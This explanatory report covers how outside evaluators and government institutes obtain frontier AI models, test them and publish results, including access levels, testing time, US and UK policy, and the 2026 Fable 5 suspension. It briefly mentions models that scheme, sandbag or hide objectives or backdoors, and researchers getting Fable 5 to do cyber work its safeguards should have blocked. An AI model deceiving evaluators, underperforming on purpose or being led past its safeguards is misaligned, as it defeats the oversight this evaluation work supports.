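# How third-party AI evaluators coordinate access to models and share findings

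## Who evaluates AI models, and what access they need

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, and of how their developers manage risk, by organisations that those developers do not own. Most of it concerns frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time and come from developers such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Developers test these models themselves and know them better than any outsider, but they also profit from releasing them, which is one reason governments, customers and insurers want a second opinion.

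A closed frontier model runs on its developer's servers, and the public uses it through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send the model prompts and receive replies. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test the model before its public release (a pre-release evaluation) or to see anything beyond its replies. Evaluators therefore work under agreements with developers, and the terms largely determine what an evaluation can find.

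*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often call audits. An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the organisation that runs it. A verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for training compute. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's activities, records and claims, often against a standard.

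### The evaluators and their tests

The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026). Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent bodies to check AI companies' work.

Most of the independent groups are nonprofits, and each has a speciality. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far a model can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. SecureBio tests whether models have biological abilities that could help someone cause harm, and whether the safeguards against such misuse work. Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave, and its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.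 Commercial firms do related work. Irregular concentrates on cybersecurity, and Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside Anthropic.

Government agencies also test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and in 2025 the US government refocused it on national security. Public agencies can bring knowledge that a company lacks. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testing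 may help particularly in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the evaluation, because agencies struggle to hire and keep specialists and to keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the staffing argument, though this doesn't make it wrong.

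These groups run different tests depending on the question they want to answer. Dangerous capability assessments test whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, such as through weapons development or cyberattacks. Propensity assessments examine what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or games its tasks. In safeguard testing, evaluators attack the protective measures, often with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Human uplift studies examine how much a model could help a malicious person carry out a harmful task in real life. Tests of the company's own safety culture and internal controls are comparatively rare.

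Few evaluators are fully independent of the companies they test. NPR reported that METR takes no direct payment from these companies, but has disclosed that free use of their products and its work with non-public models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but refuses funding that depends on the results.

### Access, time and publication

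An agreement must specify what the evaluator may access, for how long, and what it may publish. Without an agreement, the developer's ordinary terms apply. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how researchers who probe a model under those terms risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

Outside evaluators get much less time with models than the stated norms call for. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, gives a similar figure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which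 studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the Astra model and reduced the scope of its assessment, but received only four days.

A short access window mainly limits how deeply evaluators can test a model. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing benchmarks and basic attacks, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A longer window takes up more of the developer's staff time and delays releases. A model may also change so much in the last 20 business days before release that outside evaluators test a different version from the one released.

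A non-disclosure agreement usually governs what evaluators can publish, barring them from revealing confidential information without consent. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication, and typically use custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. SecureBio, which has made its terms public, sends a draft to the developer, which may mark confidential business information for removal before publication. The developer may not remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

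Evaluators also withhold information. SecureBio keeps some of its test tasks entirely private and gives developers only summary scores, so that nobody can tune a model to the test. It does not share hazardous biological details. Evaluators have not yet settled how open to be about methods when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability, according to UK AISI's notes from a discussion on the subject.

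### From black box to white box

An evaluator with black-box access can only send prompts and see the outputs. Grey-box access also includes some of the model's internals or special versions of the model. White-box access includes all the internals, including the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Writers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count access to a model version without safety training as black-box, because the evaluator still sees only the model's outputs. They also count access to the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as black-box. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same scheme but classify the raw chain of thought as grey-box. The term "black-box access" is therefore vague unless it comes with a list of the model versions and outputs the evaluator could use.

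Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make such statements comparable. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and a length of time, and includes everything in the level below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Time | When its authors would use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Pre-release queries; checkpoints (saved versions from training); a version without safety training; raw chain of thought; the option to switch safety filters off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt and tools; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
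| AL2 (grey-box) | Training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Non-public tool configurations and settings; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | A release with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Activations, gradients and logits (the model's internal states, training signals and raw scores); training towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters | Make-up of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; staff access rules | More than 20 business days | A step-change in capability, a release decision that hangs on the result, or reliable tools for private access |

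AL1 gives evaluators more access than its label suggests, because they can query a model that does not refuse. Charnock and colleagues read the EU Code as requiring signatories to give their evaluators at least AL1, though they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

Much of the benefit of AL2 is more precise measurement. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. Suppose it would produce a particular harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 200 answers has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it (0.999^200 ≈ 0.82). With log-probabilities, the logarithms of those token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer even if it never appears in the sample. Further training on chosen data can also bring out abilities that prompting does not. Charnock and colleagues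 think developers can provide AL2 now, and there are precedents. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters and details of how the safeguards work.

The argument for AL3 relies more on extrapolation from open models, whose weights anyone can download. White-box tools have exposed harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in these models, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted the tools on a closed model.

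### How thin access hides a dangerous ability

A false negative is a dangerous ability that exists but that the evaluation misses. Some invented numbers show how it happens.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 60 of 100 expert questions about handling a dangerous virus. The evaluator gets only the version meant for the public, which refuses 70 of the questions and answers 24 of the other 30 correctly. Because it scores only 24 out of 100, the evaluator reports that the model lacks the ability. The developer then supplies a version that has the same knowledge of virology but no safety training, and it answers all 100 questions and gets 80 right.

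In the first test, the model got 24 of the 30 questions it answered right, a rate high enough to make a careful evaluator suspicious. The evidence supports little more than suspicion, because the 30 might have been the easy questions, and a cautious model may give vague answers, which are harder to recognise than flat refusals. Access to the chain of thought would help, since it can show whether the model was unable or unwilling to answer.

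The score of 24 is still useful because it indicates how much help the product offers an ordinary user on release day, but it is a poor guide to what happens once someone finds a jailbreak. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, want developers to report both results. They also note that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there may be no earlier, unrestricted version to give evaluators. Someone then has to build a "helpful-only" model for the test.

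*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether more access always gives a better answer. The researchers trained small neural networks, or probes, to act as auditors, and varied how far into a model the probe had access, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Queries and probe size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access was decisive for catching a developer passing off the response to one input as the response to another. The probes also had to detect lies by four large language models. In that task, the first step into the hidden layers mattered most, and more access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the probes' training.

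Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes substitute one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that anything can replace access. A backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only on a certain trigger, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the complete training data. The disagreement looks smaller given the tasks involved. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on cases with known answers, two of their three experiments used small classifiers, and none tested a dangerous capability. An evaluator looking for an unknown flaw has no such answers to train on. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment closer to this situation, an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

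### The security case for limits

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A version of the model that never refuses requests could aid crime if an evaluator misused it or lost control of it. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access, usually just before a release.

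Hurel and colleagues set out the risks most fully. Their report draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, and it had the support of Google, which is on one side of these negotiations. They list seven categories of risk:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction, in which an adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks
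- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, the theft of an evaluator's login
- access persistence, where an account stays open after the work has ended

An "Access–Risk Matrix" then lists how much each type of access contributes to each risk, rated low, medium or high. The ability to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous, and plain querying one of the least. Querying still carries some risk because an adversary can train a copy of a model on enough of its outputs, a technique called distillation.

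Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real cases did not involve evaluation, such as an alleged theft by a former Google employee and OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. The most relevant case is from February 2023, when Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. These cases are good evidence that AI companies' secrets get out, but much weaker evidence that evaluators leak them.

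Known controls include keeping the weights on the developer's own servers while evaluators work through an API, giving evaluators accounts that expire automatically, granting only the access each test needs, and requiring data destruction by contract. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and penetration testers, the specialists they hire to break into their systems. Some tools are still clumsy. For example, secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which neither side sees the other's secrets, require all parties to be online at once. The Frontier Model Forum warns that exactly rerunning a developer's test may be infeasible if doing so would expose company secrets or infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely.

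The security argument is strongest against giving evaluators model weights or the ability to alter them, and much weaker against allowing a second or third week of testing. Extra time gives a bad actor more queries, but it mainly burdens the developer's staff and schedule.

### What evaluators received by 2026

Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice as of December 2025 and found that most third-party evaluators worked with the same public products as any user. Only a few got early or privileged access, mostly through a black-box API. A small number of collaborations with government institutes also included access to the chain of thought and internal documents. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back. Most of this work falls below AL1, the lowest of the three levels, because AL1 presumes access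 before release.

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues described access decisions as ad hoc. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reported that most third-party evaluations to date had not included access to developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough.

### Required and voluntary coordination bodies

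Each contract between an evaluator and a developer sets its own terms, and several organisations are now trying to set common ones. A voluntary coordination body is an organisation through which developers, evaluators or governments agree on shared methods and terms, but nobody has to join or obey it. Examples include the Frontier Model Forum, the AI Evaluator Forum, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten governmental members and whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance to third-party evaluators. Government-backed bodies can be voluntary too. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and its job since June 2025 has been to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards.

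A required coordination body has the legal authority to make developers accept outside evaluation, use evaluators it has approved, or hand over evaluation results.

In a mixed arrangement between these two, the state approves evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that decides which groups qualify as independent verification organisations (licensed expert bodies that check AI systems against set criteria) and whether they continue to qualify. California passed a law for such a scheme in September 2026, but it doesn't require developers to undergo evaluation. In July 2026, Illinois instead required large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

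## US government testing agreements with AI developers

The US government signed its first testing agreements with frontier developers in August 2024, in separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, 2024). Under each, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, would get access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study together how to measure capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

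CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* (2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among these companies.

The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) gives different aims, which are to understand what AI means for national security, encourage voluntary improvements to products, and keep the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. It mentions no minimum testing period, no right for CAISI to publish and no procedure for settling disagreements. The agreements themselves may cover these points, but only the announcement is public.

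### How an evaluation runs

NIST's summary is detailed enough to follow a typical evaluation from start to finish, with some gaps.

The developer first gives CAISI access to a model, often before its public release. Developers frequently supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which avoids the kind of false negative in the virology example. By itself, this is still black-box access, and NIST does not mention access to weights or internal states.

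CAISI then tests the model, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This matters most for questions about weapons or cyberattacks, where officials may want to compare the model's answers with secret information. The developer's staff could not write such a test, and those without security clearance presumably cannot see its details.

Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and the security of classified networks, reportedly also works with CAISI on evaluations through its AI Security Center, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026).

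The results go to officials and to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. NIST describes the resulting improvements as voluntary, and its summary does not mention any power for CAISI to delay a release.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many it had published, but only a handful have led to public reports, including two on American models that CAISI tested jointly with the UK institute in late 2024. CAISI has also assessed Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4, for which it does not need the developer's cooperation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often CAISI found a serious problem in an American model, or whether the developer fixed it.

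Even this limited publishing stopped in June 2026. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times. They also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued testing models internally. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In reply, a White House spokeswoman did not address the instruction but said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

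CAISI was already in a weak position. In April the White House had asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job. The Journal also reported analysts' concern that security agencies are less likely than a civilian agency to share findings with the public and other researchers.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and much of the order is about cybersecurity. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government before release.

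The framework is meant to let a developer ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide after consulting other officials, using a threshold based on the classified benchmark. If the model is covered, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose together which partners get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences.

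The order's 30-day period ends with the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed only three would still comply. A developer that allowed the full period, about 21 business days, would also meet the European norm of 20 business days. Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, a model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might not be covered.

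A May draft allowed a period of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing of an earlier version of the order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation.

Access under the order is subject to confidentiality, intellectual-property and non-disclosure requirements. The order directs agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no provision for informing the public. Section 3 also includes a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

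The order moved the main decision from a civilian agency to an intelligence agency. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role on the benchmark and the framework. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian body should do the evaluations, and Horizon considered CAISI's future role an open question.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. It continued to offer Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's safeguards, only to trusted organisations (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

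The directive did not mention American customers, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

The government did not publicly disclose a specific threat. Press reports traced the decision to Amazon researchers who had gotten Fable 5 to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter contained no details of the concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and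 fix its flaws.

Anthropic did not deny that the technique worked, but argued that it was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It distinguished the technique from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities and which no tester had found. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total working with the company to attack Fable's safeguards. Anthropic warned that recalling models over flaws of this size would halt nearly all new releases in the industry, because it doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

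Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point about other models in an open letter, and the government published no technical evidence against it. Officials seem to have objected partly to Anthropic's lack of cooperation. A senior White House official told Politico anonymously that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort".

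Anthropic had a pre-release testing agreement with the Commerce Department through CAISI, and government testers had examined Fable's safeguards. A different bureau of the department still took the model off the market three days after launch. This did not breach the agreement as NIST has described it, because CAISI's evaluations were never approvals. It does show that the agreements had no visible way to handle a serious finding that arrived after release. The finding went from outside researchers to the government, and Anthropic had to respond without a written account of it.

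The government relaxed the controls in stages. In late June it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the terms, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations.

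### OpenAI's limited release

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and the government had asked it to start with a limited release. It also said it had told officials which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

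OpenAI was not under an export-control order, and the delay lasted 12 days. But the request went further than the June order, which describes early access for the government and trusted partners and has no provision for officials to decide when the public gets a model. The framework also did not yet exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations could use their strongest cybersecurity models, through programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who got access to the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In the same week the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for government and companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities together.

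### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events add up to a licensing system. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists what outsiders still don't know about it, including which models it covers, who has seen the rules, and whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which depends on the same developers for early access.

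Conner makes the fuller argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). A licensing authority sets standards that a product must meet and decides when it may go on sale. Conner thinks the administration now does both for frontier models, and also decides who may use them early. In his account, this power comes from combining a voluntary framework with a demonstrated willingness to use export controls, which serve as an implicit threat to any company that declines to cooperate.

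People with quite different politics have described US policy as de facto licensing of AI models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, interpreted OpenAI's limited release as a sign that Anthropic's treatment was becoming industry-wide policy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute described a "de facto licensing regime" that could turn out more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

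The administration rejects the description. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, and the administration can also point to the disclaimer in the June order. Mail.ru's Russian-language summary of the CNBC report (2026) includes a longer version of the reply, in which the official says that testing with government experts is voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

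The disclaimer does not fully answer Conner, because it covers only what Section 3 of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic under separate export-control powers. A company can still have good reason to fear refusing a review that the order describes as voluntary. It matters more whether a developer could decline the review and release its model without consequences.

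Cooperation is probably not voluntary for Anthropic, because Lutnick's letter made cooperation on future models one of the company's commitments, and breaching them could bring the controls back. The evidence is weaker for other developers. Conner is certain that OpenAI had Anthropic's case in mind when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. This is plausible because the two cases were two weeks apart, but OpenAI has described its decision as part of its continuing engagement with the government. A developer may also have its own reasons to accept a short delay, such as avoiding blame for a cyberattack.

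Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. He objects that a president can take such action without a statute, published criteria or clear access to the courts, and could favour a friendly company or give one political party's committee a model before its rival. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review. Anthropic took much the same position on the day of the shutdown, when it supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Bills now before Congress would create versions of such a power.

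The Atlantic Council raises a narrower legal objection. Export controls on software normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and the bureau often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In Anthropic's case, the bureau suspended an entire commercial service for all foreign nationals, then negotiated the terms for restoring it in private. Other developers therefore cannot learn from the case what would trigger a suspension or how to end one.

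### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the government would not publish the framework, although they also planned a public event to promote it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review whose terms they had never seen.

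Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model only because Altman mentioned it, calling the process "productive". The secrecy also makes the licensing dispute hard to settle. The best evidence for the administration's side would be a developer that declined a review and released its model freely, but outsiders could not identify one.

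The White House defends the secrecy by saying that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information. That is a strong reason to withhold test questions and details of vulnerabilities. But it does little to justify withholding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for passing, as Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) argues. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluation was competent, or whether a company passed on merit or because of its political connections. The White House also defended withholding unclassified material. Its spokesperson said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (2026) reported.

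That report covered a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. The group had requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and then sued four agencies. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). That month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

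On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any information on the Trump administration's AI testing framework, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). The office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that it could not release even part of one.

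The office had to list the records it withheld, and that list is the most specific public information about the framework so far. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes one of them, a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal communications. The list also includes a 24 May draft of the executive order, with a discussion of the government's legal authority.

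## The UK institute and the international network of government evaluators

UK AISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. It is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and receives advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (October 2026).

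### How the UK institute gets models

UK AISI has made these agreements separately with each company. By September 2025 it had voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day CAISI did. The Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can cope with advanced AI.

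UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, gives some reasons for developers to cooperate. The institute can confirm a company's claims without having a commercial stake in them, and it can tell the company which attacks get past its safeguards. The institute added that the science was too new for outside evaluators to certify a model as safe. This probably makes cooperation less risky for a developer, because the institute issues no verdict that could hold up a release.

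At that time the institute tested in three tiers. The first, light automated testing, took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. A worrying result led to a second tier with more manual work, which took another week or two. The third tier used expert attackers and sometimes studies of human users, and could take several weeks. If a developer allows only two weeks, the institute therefore has time only for the first tier and perhaps a hurried second, even if the early results are worrying.

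The institute has deeper access to models than most outside evaluators. As a "trusted testing partner", it can switch off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026). Its access to the chain of thought has also widened. When it tested an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 for *Investigating models for misalignment* (UK AISI, November 2025), it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. By October 2026, a team at the institute could read the full reasoning of five Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The team still lacked information about how the developers had trained these models, which limited what it could conclude about the causes of bad behaviour.

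Like CAISI, the institute needs no permission to test open models. In July 2026 it reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

American policy complicates the institute's position. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations after the export controls of June 2026 ended. Yet the institute was testing Mythos 5 in late July, presumably with separate permission. It did not mention the restrictions in its published account of the testing.

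### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published little about its safety testing for several weeks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other developers had made these voluntary pledges around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The parliamentarians complained in part that Google had not made clear whether government evaluators had tested the model before its public release.

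Google told TIME magazine that it was honouring its commitments, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, as they had its other models. But TIME reported that the institute received the model only after its public release.

Google's statement and the critics' complaint can both be true, because testing after release still counts as a check. The Seoul pledges asked companies to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could satisfy that pledge by explaining that no outsiders had taken part. Google's slow reporting was a stronger basis for the complaint than when the institute got the model. Nobody had the authority to rule on either issue. The dispute did not end the relationship, and Google DeepMind signed its memorandum with the institute four months later.

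### Joint tests with the United States

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and make it easier for experts to move between the institutes. They published two joint evaluations of models they had tested before release, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

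The institutes each ran their own tests on the same model, in areas such as cybersecurity and software development, and then reported the results together. The American institute had said that August that it would work closely with its British partner on feedback to the two companies. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale, about four weeks later for Claude and two weeks for o1, so the public could not consider the findings before release.

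The American and British institutes ranked the upgraded Claude differently when they used different hacking tests. On 40 public challenges, the American institute found that Claude solved 32.5 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them private, and on those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice Claude solved 36 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the best comparison model. These gaps are small, and neither set of tasks was large enough to settle which model was the better hacker, although either institute's report alone would have suggested a clearer answer.

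The UK and US governments still test models together, though their latest joint report concerned a Chinese model. In July 2026, UK AISI published a preliminary assessment, done with CAISI, which found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. A month earlier, officials in Washington had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A foreign partner can still publish work done with CAISI, at least when it does not concern an American company's model.

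### The international network

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it describes the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's published aims concern methods of measurement and do not include obtaining models from developers.

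Members have compared their testing methods in joint exercises. In the first, held in time for the founding meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They measured its general academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without making things up, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method, and even the choice of hosting service, affected the scores.

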